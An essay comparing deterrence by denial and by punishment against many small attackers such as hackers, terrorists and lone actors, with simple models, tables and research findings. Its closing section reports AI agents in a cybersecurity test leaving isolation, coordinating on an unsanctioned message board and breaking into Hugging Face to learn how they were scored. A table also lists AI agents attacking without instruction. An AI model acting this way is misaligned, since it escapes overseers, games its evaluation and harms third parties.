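# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment against many small attackers

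## The two kinds of deterrence and what makes attackers diffuse

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose from it. It has two main forms. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, hard to carry out, or of little benefit if it succeeds. A good lock deters a thief this way, and a strong garrison deters an invader. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeded. The thief might face prison, and the invader might face air raids on its own cities. Most governments, police forces and companies use some of each and must decide how to split their money between them.

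Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when theorists usually pictured the attacker as one large state. A good deal of harm now comes from diffuse attackers, meaning many small, independent people or groups that are cheap to equip and hard to identify in advance. The two kinds of deterrence may not work equally well against them, and to find out, we need to describe fairly exactly what each kind does.

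### Snyder's distinction

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the distinction in a 1959 Princeton monograph and built it into a wider theory of military policy in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). For him, denial meant forces that could stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant the threat of nuclear retaliation. Later definitions keep this logic without specifying the weapons. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025) describes denial as convincing an adversary that it cannot achieve its objective, and punishment as convincing it that the harm from the response will outweigh the gains from the action. Its examples of a response include sanctions as well as airstrikes.

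Snyder also separated deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A wall can do both, and one that fails to discourage attackers may still keep them out.

Aihito Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* draws on the 1959 monograph to compare the two kinds of threat. A defender will very probably carry out a threat of denial, and the harm to the attacker is fairly small and can be estimated in advance. Punishment may do enormous harm, but the attacker can't easily work out how much, and the defender may hesitate to inflict it because a nuclear power that retaliates invites retaliation in turn. Punishment is also less certain than denial in ordinary crime, though for a different reason. A prison sentence needs a victim who reports the crime, a detective who solves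 it and a court that convicts, whereas a lock works without anyone having to decide anything.

Snyder conceded that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. For example, a guard who catches a burglar prevents the theft and also starts the process of punishing the burglar.

Cold War theorists nonetheless focused mostly on punishment. Austin Long's *From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a history of deterrence research at RAND, the American think tank where many early theorists worked, attributes this to nuclear weapons, which made denial unpromising. This was especially true once both sides had intercontinental missiles that neither could reliably shoot down. If a few warheads can destroy a country, even a defence that stops most incoming warheads denies the attacker little. So people came to use "deterrence" to mean the threat of retaliation. Richard Marsh, reviewing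 the 2021 essay collection *Deterrence by Denial* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, complains that denial received too little theoretical attention as a result.

George W. Bush relied on this narrow usage in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002), when he said that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". He had just defined deterrence as the promise of massive retaliation against nations, and on that definition he was nearly right. But the definition leaves out deterrence by denial, the other half of Snyder's subject, and Bush's argument gives no reason to think that terrorists are indifferent to whether a bomb will get through a checkpoint.

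### The attacker's inequality

Suppose someone is considering a single attack. Let *s* be the chance that it succeeds and *B* the gain if it does. Let *q* be the chance that somebody punishes the attacker, *F* the size of the penalty, and *k* the cost of trying, which the attacker pays whatever happens. A risk-neutral attacker, meaning one who cares about the average result and not about how widely results vary, attacks when

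*sB > qF + k*

The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected penalty plus the outlay.

Wikipedia's *Deterrence theory* gives the same comparison without *k*. Yamashita uses a formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to hold when *p(C + R) > (1 − p)B*, where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the attacker's costs, *R* the damage the attacker expects to suffer and *B* the gain. Because George's formula has a single probability, the attacker either meets retaliation or collects the gain, never both. That simplification is tolerable for an invasion but bad for crime, which needs separate probabilities for success and punishment because a fraudster can spend the money and go to prison months later.

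If *B* is 100, *s* is 0.5, *q* is 0.05, *F* is 400 and *k* is 10, the expected gain is 50. The expected penalty of 20 and the outlay of 10 add up to 30, which is less than the gain, so attacking is worthwhile.

A defender can reverse this by denial. If better protection cuts *s* to 0.2, the expected gain drops to 20 while the right side stays at 30, so the attacker is deterred. The defender can also use punishment, leaving protection as it was and raising *q* to 0.11. The expected penalty then rises to 44 and the right side to 54, which is more than the expected gain of 50.

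The table gives the point at which the attack stops paying when a defender changes one term and leaves the others alone.

| Term | Kind of deterrence that changes it | Starting value | Attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, chance of success | Denial | 0.5 | below 0.3 |
| *B*, gain from success | Denial | 100 | below 60 |
| *k*, cost of trying | Denial | 10 | above 30 |
| *q*, chance of punishment | Punishment | 0.05 | above 0.10 |
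| *F*, size of the penalty | Punishment | 400 | above 800 |

These numbers are made up, so they can't show whether cutting *s* by two fifths is cheaper than doubling *q*. That depends on what locks and detectives cost, and on how many attackers each has to deal with. Some measures also don't fit neatly into the table. Resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, lowers *B* without stopping any attacks. Disruption, direct action against an attacker's tools, servers or money, works even if it deters nobody.

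Every term in the inequality is the attacker's own estimate. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), calls deterrence a psychological process that depends on perceptions, which limits denial as well as punishment. A defence that attackers don't know about will block them without deterring them. Marsh reports a similar argument by Martin Libicki, a contributor to the 2021 collection. An attacker can learn whether a computer network is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it, so Libicki concludes that the prospects for deterrence by denial in cyberspace are dim. He may be right about deterrence in the strict sense, but an impenetrable network still keeps out the hackers who try to get in.

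The inequality also leaves out conscience, which Snyder counted among the things that hold an aggressor back. Conscience stops most people before they make any such calculation. *F* has very little effect on someone willing to die in the attack, but *s* may matter to them as much as ever.

### Four features of diffuse attackers

A nuclear-armed rival is close to an ideal subject for deterrence by punishment. The defender can do little about *s*. But even if *s* is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, including a *q* of only 0.05, any penalty above 1,800 is enough to deter, and a nuclear arsenal can impose a penalty of practically any size. Retaliation doesn't have to be likely, but it does need a target, and a rival state has a capital, an army and a population in known locations. There is also little doubt about who the suspects are. Nye points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons,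 that the isotopes in their nuclear material are relatively well known, and that anyone else who wants a bomb faces serious obstacles.

Diffuse attackers differ from such a rival in four separate ways.

Diffuse attackers are numerous. The inequality describes one attacker's decision, so it leaves out how many attackers are making that decision. A defender with a 99% chance of deterring each attacker will probably not be attacked by a single rival, but should expect ten attacks from a thousand independent attackers. Nye cites a Pentagon figure of more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day. That figure counts attempts, not people, and most are trivial, but nobody has ever had to deter nuclear strikes at such a rate.

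The attackers' means are cheap, so *k* is low. The White House wrote in its 2002 national security strategy that enemies once needed great armies and great industrial capabilities to endanger America, but that networks of individuals could now do great harm for less than the price of a single tank. Software can cost much less than that. Nye observes that any number of people can write a few lines of malicious code or buy them on the dark web.

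The attackers are anonymous, which lowers *q*. Before an attack, the defender doesn't know whom to watch or warn. Afterwards, the defender faces the problem of attribution, which is finding out who did it with enough confidence to act. Attribution can stay wrong for a long time, even when the case is famous and the victim is rich. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. According to Nye, the US Justice Department had by 2015 identified the hackers as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

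Last, they have little that a defender can hold at risk, which limits *F*. A state can lose cities, and a company can lose its licence and bank accounts. A teenager with a laptop in a country that won't extradite has much less that a defender can reach.

Real attackers often have some of the four features and lack others, so it helps to consider each feature separately, as Long does for armed groups. Hizballah in Lebanon and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka both used suicide attacks, and in 2002 many Americans would have called them undeterrable. But both held territory, and Long argues that this gave them something to lose. The Tigers often kept ceasefires, and Hizballah was willing to negotiate in 2006 once the harm from its war with Israel became clear. Al-Qaeda was harder to threaten because it had no geographic "address". Small groups that organised themselves, like those behind the train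 and bus bombings in Madrid and London, were the hardest to detect in advance. Long thinks denial is still an option against such groups, since they might give up rather than risk failure, but he offers this as a conjecture and gives no example of a group that did.

Hackers divide in the same way. A state's hackers may stay anonymous for months, but once someone identifies them, there is a government to sanction. In *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2023) argue that ideas from nuclear punishment fit cyberspace badly and that denial fits it better. They want denial to centre on operations against the attackers rather than simply on stronger defences.

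When all four features are present, *q* in the example might fall to 0.01, *F* to 100 and *k* to 1, which lowers the right side of the inequality from 30 to 2. Both kinds of deterrence then become harder. To deter by punishment alone, with *s* still at 0.5, the defender would have to raise *q* from one in a hundred to about one in two. To deter by denial alone, the defender would have to cut *s* below 0.02, where 0.2 used to be enough, because an attacker who risks almost nothing will accept very poor odds. But denial still stops attacks when it is too weak to deter them. With *s* at 0.2 the attackers keep coming, but four in five attempts fail. If the defender instead raises *q* to 0.2 and leaves *s* at 0.5, the attackers also keep coming, and half their attempts succeed.

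Cheap AI has made the question pressing because it changes several of these terms at once. When Nye wrote, malicious code was easy to buy, but a previously unknown software flaw was expensive, and using one well took skill. In 2026 anyone can pay a monthly subscription for AI agents that write and run code with little supervision. People can also download capable models and run them on their own or rented machines, where the developer never sees the requests. These tools lower *k* and raise *s* for people who could not have mounted the attack themselves, so there are more attackers. Running a model privately also removes one place where someone might have identified them. None of this increases what they stand to lose. Defenders can use the same tools, and defensive accelerationism, the view that society should speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power, is largely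 a bet that denial can keep up. Whether it can depends on how the costs of denial and punishment grow with the number of attackers. It is an open question which of the two, if either, still deters thousands of anonymous attackers who spend almost nothing and have nothing to lose.

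## What counts as denial

People who recommend denial against hackers or terrorists can mean different things by it. They may mean a firewall that keeps intruders out, the discouragement of intruders who hear about the firewall, or a sticker advertising a firewall that doesn't exist. A defender can have any of these without the others, so it matters which one people mean.

### Secret defences and convincing fakes

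Suppose a company installs an excellent system for catching intruders and tells nobody. Hackers attack the company as often as before, and nearly all of them fail. The system defends the company without deterring anyone. Now suppose a shopkeeper screws an empty alarm box to the wall. The box couldn't stop a burglar, but burglars who think the alarm is real leave the shop alone.

The empty box counts as deterrence by denial, even though it would never make a burglary fail, because it lowers *s*, the burglar's estimate of the chance of success. That estimate determines how many people attack, and the real chance, *r*, determines how many of them succeed.

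Suppose there are a hundred potential attackers like the one in the earlier example, who each gain 100 from a successful attack and expect to lose 30 in penalties and outlay. They attack if they put *s* above 0.3. All of them start with *s* at 0.5, and the true figure, *r*, is also 0.5. Ten of them never look at a target's defences. A strong defence cuts *r* to 0.05. A convincing display of defences, real or not, cuts *s* to 0.05 for the ninety who look.

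| Protection | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Strong defence, kept secret | 100 | 5 |
| Convincing fake | 10 | 5 |
| Strong defence, on display | 10 | 0.5 |

Suppose 100 people are thinking of robbing a shop. A secret defence that stops 95 of them and a fake one that scares off 95 both let five through at first. As word of the failures spreads, the secret defence starts to deter people as a visible one would. But once people hear that five thieves got past the fake, the shopkeeper might as well have no protection. A bluff is a poor choice against many small attackers because some of them will test any defence, and hackers trade what they find. A little secrecy can still help a real defence. If thieves know that some cars carry hidden trackers but not which ones, they have to worry about every car.

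The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions. A defender who threatens punishment has to convince the attacker about a choice the defender will make later, while a defender with a wall only has to convince the attacker about the wall. John Sawyer, a contributor to the 2021 collection that Marsh reviewed for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thinks denial should be called "dissuasion by denial" because of this difference. A threat of punishment is conditional (if you attack, we will retaliate), whereas a defence changes the situation the attacker already faces.

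### The borderline cases

Many measures are harder to classify than a lock or a threat of prison. With diffuse attackers, a good test for denial is whether the measure would still work if nobody ever learned who the attacker was. A threat of punishment wouldn't, because there would be nobody to punish.

Some attackers lose something in the attempt itself. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023), an article in the *International Studies Review*, argues that costs matter in denial as well as in punishment. It therefore rejects the common shorthand that punishment adds costs and denial takes away benefits, which would make a minefield a kind of punishment. Instead, it sorts threats by whether the means are offensive and whether the defender would use them before or after the unwanted act. A lock and a pre-emptive raid both come before the act, for instance, but only the raid is offensive.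 This classification leaves a middle ground between pure denial and pure punishment.

An essay on alliances in The American Interest says that denial, like punishment, depends on fear of losses, but that under denial the attacker suffers them during the aggression and where it happens. This distinction is more useful for anonymous attackers, because imposing a loss on the spot doesn't require finding anyone later. If a company plants decoy files that infect the thief's computer, the thief loses something even if nobody knows his name. Losses like this raise *k*, the cost of trying, and count as denial. If a guard catches a burglar, the confiscated tools are part of *k*, while the prison sentence is part of *F*, the penalty.

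A tripwire force looks like denial but is mostly a threat of punishment. It is a small body of troops, too weak to win, stationed where an invader would have to attack them. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. It couldn't have held the city, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. It is doubtful whether the garrison deterred anyone. Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, cite archival evidence that Moscow never intended to attack West Berlin. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) recommends deploying enough troops to shift the local balance of power on their own, which amounts to replacing punishment with denial. Similarly, a burglar alarm is part of denial if it brings guards in time to save the jewellery, but part of punishment if it only records a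 face for the police.

Resilience counts as denial when the attacker's gain depends on lasting damage, because it lowers *B*, the gain from success. A hospital with good backups can restore its files without paying the gang that encrypted them. But backups don't help against a gang that copied the files and threatens to publish them. Quick recovery also does little to reduce the gain of a terrorist who wanted attention and has already received it.

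A ban on paying ransoms also lowers *B*. It counts as denial against the attacker, but it works by threatening to punish victims who pay, so a government can enforce it without finding a single hacker. Unlike locks and backups, a ban can leave victims worse off if it fails to deter attacks. If gangs don't believe in the ban, or expect victims to pay in secret, they keep attacking, and the victims who obey the law lose the chance to buy their data back.

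Seizing an attacker's servers is the hardest case to classify. Borghard and Lonergan would call it denial, since their version of denial relies on constant operations against hackers rather than on forces held in reserve. But taking away people's tools is different from persuading them not to attack. Alex Wilner, who co-edited the 2021 collection, writes in a chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* that "defeat is not deterrence", because an attacker who has lost the ability to act has no choice left to make. On that view, a seizure is disruption, and it becomes deterrence by denial only when hackers who still have their servers expect to lose them and decide that attacking isn't worth the trouble.

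Seizures are also only moderately suited to anonymous attackers, because the defender needn't know the hacker's name but does have to find the servers. A firewall requires neither. Counting seizures as plain denial therefore credits denial with results that depend partly on detective work.

### When nobody is deterred

Even if a lock deters nobody, it still stops most of the people who try it, whereas a threat of prison that fails to deter a thief doesn't prevent the theft. The same holds in war, according to the essay in The American Interest. If deterrence fails, a defender can fight and win more easily with the tools of denial than with those of punishment. An enemy under bombardment can decide how much more to endure, but one whose army can't get past the defences doesn't have that choice.

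This is the main asymmetry between the two kinds of deterrence, and it counts heavily in favour of denial. It doesn't prove that denial is more cost-effective, partly because punishment can prevent crimes without deterring anyone. If a burglar was committing twenty burglaries a year and nobody takes his place, a two-year prison sentence prevents forty, even if he and every other burglar ignored the threat.

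Incapacitation narrows the gap a good deal when a few prolific offenders do most of the harm. It hardly helps against a thousand people who each attack once, and it doesn't help at all against a suicide bomber. It also comes after at least one attack, which is too late if a single attack could be catastrophic.

Punishment can also cost less than denial. A government seldom has to carry out a threat that everyone believes, whereas a shopkeeper has to buy a lock whether or not a thief ever comes. Denial's advantage over punishment also depends on how good the defence is. An airport scanner that misses most weapons will usually fail to stop a terrorist, and it won't deter one who knows how poor it is.

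### Whether attackers notice

One objection to deterrence by denial is that attackers have to notice a defence and believe it works, and the defender may have no safe way of persuading them. States often show commitment by doing something expensive, but the expense doesn't show that the defence works. The United States spent years and a great deal of money on BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack, but the technology performed poorly. An attacker who knew the budget would have learned very little about whether the samplers worked.

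Demonstrating the defenses would be more persuasive, but it can reveal their gaps. For example, a map of sensors also shows where there are none. The most capable and determined attackers can best use this information, so a defender might deter a hundred amateurs but help one expert, which is a bad trade if one attack could kill thousands of people.

States have intelligence services to study an enemy's defences, but an attacker acting alone may do no research at all, and publicity about the defences might even give such a person ideas or suggest a different method. In *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) warn that having a capability, or even demonstrating it, isn't necessarily enough, because the target has to understand the message. They add that the difficulties get worse with groups that don't work for a state. Martin Libicki, cited by Marsh in *Strategic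 Studies Quarterly*, argues that hackers do most of their work before they strike, so whether they go ahead depends on their confidence in their own preparations rather than on the quality of the defence.

The historical evidence is mostly inconclusive. Marsh complains that the case studies in the 2021 collection describe Israeli and Japanese missile defences without showing that any enemy gave up an attack because of them. Kirchofer's *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial* argued that repeated failure can deter even a bitterly hostile group, using the example of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, whose border with Israel was then mostly quiet. Hamas broke through that border in October 2023. It may have been deterred during the quiet years, or it may have been preparing, and an outside observer would have had trouble telling which.

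The best reply to the objection is that attackers can learn about a defence from other people's failures. Thieves can hear that a vault keeps defeating break-ins even if the bank publishes nothing, and a record of failures reveals much less than a blueprint. Some defences stay strong even when almost every detail is public. Cryptographers, for example, publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret. A defence also doesn't have to look perfect, as long as it convinces attackers that an attack will fail or won't be worth the effort. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, which the editors of the 2021 collection wrote for per Concordiam, makes this point but concedes that a highly motivated attacker may go ahead even when failure is likely.

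Attackers who never look for defences are at least as big a problem for punishment as for denial. Someone who doesn't check for locks probably doesn't know the likely sentence either, but a lock will still stop him. Wilner notes that coercion works best against a known adversary, since anonymity makes threats harder to communicate. Anyone who turns up will encounter a lock, even if the defender doesn't know who they are. The objection still holds where showing a defence would weaken it and one successful attack would be a disaster. In those cases, the defender should keep the defence secret and give up its deterrent effect.

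### Cheap attempts and the Stimson Center's argument

*Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons to doubt that better cyber defence and resilience will eventually persuade hackers to give up, as officials tend to assume. First, hackers lose at most some code or a way in when an attack fails, which makes trying again only slightly harder or more expensive, whereas an army loses soldiers and equipment and is weaker for its next attack. Second, a failed attack can teach hackers about the target's defences, so their next attempt may be more likely to succeed.

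The Microsoft-funded report calls defence inherently valuable and recommends spending more on it, but argues that governments should also set clear red lines and penalise those who cross them.

A hacker who wants money cares about the average cost of a success rather than the cost of another attempt. That average is *k*/*s*, where *k* is the cost of an attempt and *s* is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an attempt costs 1, a success brings in 100, and there is no punishment. If half of all attempts succeed, each success costs 2 on average. If a better defence lets through only one attempt in two hundred, each success costs 200, twice what it brings in, so a sensible hacker stops even though an attempt still costs 1.

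That reply works less well as attempts get cheaper. If an attempt costs 0.01, a success still costs only 2 when one attempt in two hundred gets through. The defender would have to push *s* below one in ten thousand before the attack became unprofitable. Attackers could also make a hundred times as many attempts and succeed as often as before. AI agents that can probe targets around the clock make it easier to attack cheaply and often, so Siebens and Pytlak's argument has probably become stronger since they published it.

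Siebens and Pytlak's evidence is less convincing than their reasoning. They point out that malicious activity remains massive despite better defences. But Borghard and Lonergan warn that attempts are a poor measure of deterrence, because they can remain numerous even if hackers now have to spend more to get in. The trend doesn't favour punishment either. Siebens and Pytlak report that the United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over cyberattacks since 2015, and that countries publicly named as culprits don't seem to have changed their behaviour much. They blame this on vague thresholds and inconsistent enforcement. They may be right, but a supporter of denial could just as easily blame the continued attacks on inconsistent patching.

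The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* compares deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, which governments prevent only imperfectly, and reserves the standard of total prevention for nuclear weapons. By the standard for crime, a defence that discourages half of all hackers works well.

How much hackers learn by failing depends on the defence. Enough guesses will break a weak password, and each wrong guess narrows the search, but attempts to exploit a properly repaired flaw will fail however often they are repeated. A hacker who gets caught trying a new flaw may reveal it to the defender, who can repair it and warn others. If attempts will be nearly free, defenders should spend first on protections that repeated attempts don't weaken, even if those protections don't discourage any hackers.

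## What punishment needs in order to deter

Five conditions have to hold for a threat of punishment to deter. One is that the attacker can be identified, which a lock doesn't require.

- Somebody detects the attack. A homeowner soon notices a broken window, but a company may never learn that someone copied its files.
- Somebody identifies the attacker with enough confidence to act.
- The authorities can reach the attacker, or at least something the attacker owns.
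- The attacker expects the authorities to carry out the penalty.
- The attacker minds the penalty.

Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose defenders detect 90% of attacks, identify the attacker in 70% of those, and can reach 70% of the people they identify. The authorities then carry out the penalty 80% of the time, as attackers know, and 80% of attackers would mind it. Each figure is fairly high, but 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.28, so only about 28% of attacks lead to a penalty that the attacker minds. The product of the first four figures, about 0.35, is *q*, the chance of punishment in the attacker's inequality. The fifth belongs with *F*, the size of the penalty.

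For a hacker working from abroad, the chance of identification might be 0.3 and the chance of reaching the hacker 0.1. If the other figures stay the same, *q* falls to about 0.02. Perfect detection would hardly raise it. An extradition treaty that raised the chance of reaching the hacker to 0.5 would bring *q* to about 0.11, just enough to deter the attacker in the original example.

In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the evidence on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin similarly divides the certainty of punishment into the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence. He adds that equal increases in these chances needn't deter equally. Arrest is itself a penalty, because people can lose their friends and their job over it even if prosecutors drop the case.

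Punishment also deters only if people believe they will escape it by holding back, as Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) point out in *Deterring Terrorism*. Suppose someone expects a 5% chance of punishment after attacking and a 3% chance after doing nothing, because the police often arrest the wrong people. Only the difference of two percentage points gives that person a reason not to attack. Poor attribution therefore weakens deterrence both by letting guilty people escape punishment and by getting innocent people punished.

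### Certainty and severity

If *q* is hard to raise, a government could raise *F* instead. The economist Gary Becker argued for this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. If they are risk-neutral, they care only about the product *qF*. A 5% chance of losing 400, a 1% chance of losing 2,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 20,000 each give an expected loss of 20, so they should deter equally well.

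But catching more offenders requires expensive police and courts, whereas a government can raise a fine tenfold at almost no cost. The cheapest policy in this simple case is therefore to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. If that worked in practice, it would hardly matter that diffuse attackers are difficult to catch.

One difficulty with severe penalties is that most offenders can't pay an enormous fine, and prison costs money. In *Swift and Certain Punishment*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Hahn (2025) notes that longer sentences use up cells, so with a fixed budget, making punishment more severe makes it less certain. Very heavy penalties can also make crimes worse, because a kidnapper who already faces life in prison, for example, has little more to lose by killing the victim.

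Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its size. In his model, that implies offenders like risk and would rather face a 1% chance of losing 2,000 than a 5% chance of losing 400.

Later evidence mostly supports the judges. Of the five studies of the threat of prison that Nagin singles out as convincing, three found no clear effect from tougher penalties. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. In a national survey, young men thought their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points when they reached adulthood, but the crimes they reported showed no convincing change.

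California's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction, deterred some people. Those with two strikes were arrested about 20% less often than similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. But the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. A much milder threat worked better. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were far more willing to pay when the alternative was a short but almost certain stay in jail.

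The survey of young men weakens the case for certainty as well as severity, because it was their perceived chance of jail that rose. Nagin's claim is accordingly narrower than the usual slogan. He argues that the certainty of being caught deters much more than whatever happens afterwards. Most of this research is about making long sentences longer, so it doesn't show that a government could abolish penalties and rely on arrests. The people who owed fines paid because they wanted to avoid jail.

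Like denial, punishment deters according to what attackers believe. The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) reviews studies that ask people how likely they think they are to be caught. Those who see a higher risk often commit fewer offences, but the effect is usually small. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Publicity can raise the perceived risk for a while, as it did in a crackdown on drunk driving, but drivers eventually realised that the police still caught very few people and went back to their old habits.

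Tyler also cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect. If that is even roughly right, Becker's substitution fails for most diffuse attackers, because no increase in *F* will deter a hacker who treats a 2% risk as zero. But the threshold is only a rough figure for ordinary crime, and a professional criminal who tracks gains and losses may well respond to smaller risks.

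Much of the best evidence that the certainty of punishment matters comes from police patrols. When the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's worst crime spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", by being present, and less by tracking down offenders afterwards. He found no evidence that answering calls faster leads to more arrests, and he doubts that better investigations add much.

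A sentinel, like the guard who catches a burglar, deters in a way that is close to denial. An officer on the corner also meets several conditions for punishment at once, by seeing the crime, seeing who is committing it and being near enough to catch them. Nobody can watch a hacker in another country this way, so the research on certainty gives less support to punishing hackers after the event than it first appears to.

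### Which condition fails

The table lists six kinds of attacker, the condition that usually fails first for each, and whether denial would deter them. Real attackers can fit more than one row.

| Attacker | Condition that usually fails | Would denial deter them? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | Identification or reach | Yes, if a success costs more than it earns |
| Thrill-seeker | Expecting the penalty | Sometimes, though a hard target can be a prize |
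| Member of an organised movement | Minding a personal penalty | Often, if failure would hurt the cause |
| Person ready to die | Minding any personal penalty | Yes, if the attack would probably fail |
| Criminal sheltered by a state | Reach | Yes, as for other profit-seekers |
| AI agent acting without instruction | Minding the penalty | Possibly, if it avoids plans that look likely to fail |

According to Tyler, deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but works poorly for crimes that express anger or happen in the heat of the moment. Even so, an online fraudster who greatly fears prison may ignore the threat, because the police are unlikely to find out who sent a fraudulent email. Denial still works, because it reduces what the fraudster can earn.

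Thrill-seekers are almost the opposite. A teenager who breaks into a school's network to impress friends might be easy to find and terrified of arrest, but may not have thought about being arrested beforehand. Hahn argues that punishment that is certain but mild helps to show who can learn from a threat and who can't. His examples include a South Dakota programme that breath-tests drunk drivers twice a day and briefly jails them each time they fail. Most comply, but the programme starts with a list of names, which defenders against anonymous attackers don't have. Denial may bore some thrill-seekers into giving up, but others will enjoy the challenge.

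A state can shelter criminals from punishment even when investigators know who they are, so a government that wants to punish them has to put pressure on the host. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, calls this indirect deterrence and gives the example of Washington telling Iran that it will hold Iran accountable for attacks by Hizballah. The host can be located and has plenty to lose, but the threat has to be in proportion to the harm. Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to be able to deter sponsorship of large terrorist attacks, while a capable sponsor may get away with supporting small ones. Such threats may therefore do little for victims of cybercrime, since even a thousand modest thefts may never cause a crisis between governments.

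### Deterring terrorists

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that even if members of a terrorist group are willing to die, punishment may deter the people who support them. A large attack also needs financiers, suppliers, recruiters and sometimes a friendly government, and many of these people are less committed than the bomber. A government can find and freeze a rich donor's bank accounts, so a reputation for pursuing donors after an attack may discourage the next one. Trager and Zagorcheva were responding to a view common after the attacks of September 2001, that nobody could deter terrorists because they were irrational, cared only about their cause and had no "return address".

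Their second argument is that threats of punishment deter better early in a plot, when success is less likely. Planning for the 2001 attacks began in 1996, and at each stage the people involved could have decided not to go on. Suppose a helper values a successful attack at 100 and thinks the plot has a 10% chance of working. The expected gain is 10, so a 5% chance of a penalty of 400, which is an expected loss of 20, is enough to deter. On the morning of the attack, when the chance of success is 80%, the expected gain is 80 and the same threat is far too weak. However, Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

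They also argue that a state can threaten a movement's political goals, which its members may value more than their lives. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines with past links to al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. The Philippine government was willing to concede some of the Front's aims. The United States threatened to list the Front as a terrorist organisation and to withdraw $30 million in aid from the area. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence about other militants.

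This is good evidence that pressure can change what an armed group does, though the Front also had rewards to gain and had started peace talks before 2001. The method suits groups with local aims that an outside power can accept. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that the method can't deter highly motivated groups whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's. At best such a group waits while it prepares something worse. They think denial can help against every type of group, because hardened targets and a refusal to make concessions reduce what terrorism achieves.

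Tyler is more pessimistic than Trager and Zagorcheva, and concludes from limited research that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end terrorism. The two positions are partly compatible because Tyler mostly studies why individuals join and attack, while Trager and Zagorcheva study organisations that have something to bargain over.

Statistical studies haven't settled what punishment needs in order to deter. Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues reported in 2023 that arrests and convictions, but not longer sentences, reduced terrorism in 28 European countries, which seemed to fit the familiar finding that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. But Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, couldn't reproduce the result. His estimates were at least 77.7% smaller. The variable meant to measure the attack rate took 292 different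 values where there had been no attacks, and once he stopped treating missing data as real observations, none of the effects was statistically significant. The European study should therefore carry very little weight. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025), a later comparison of several settings, warns that findings from one place may not apply elsewhere.

Most of Trager and Zagorcheva's argument doesn't apply to an attacker who acts alone. They assume that a large attack requires people with different jobs, and they look for the members who are easiest to frighten. Someone who drives a car into a crowd has no financier or sponsor. He may have a political goal, but a government can't offer to respect it in return for his restraint if it doesn't know he exists. Their point about timing still holds in theory, since a loner may also have doubts at the start, but without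 accomplices he leaves fewer messages and payments for the police to notice.

AI could extend this problem to more serious attacks. If a loner can get technical help from software, he no longer needs an expert who might refuse, talk to the police or worry about prison.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent may be harder to threaten than any of these people. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

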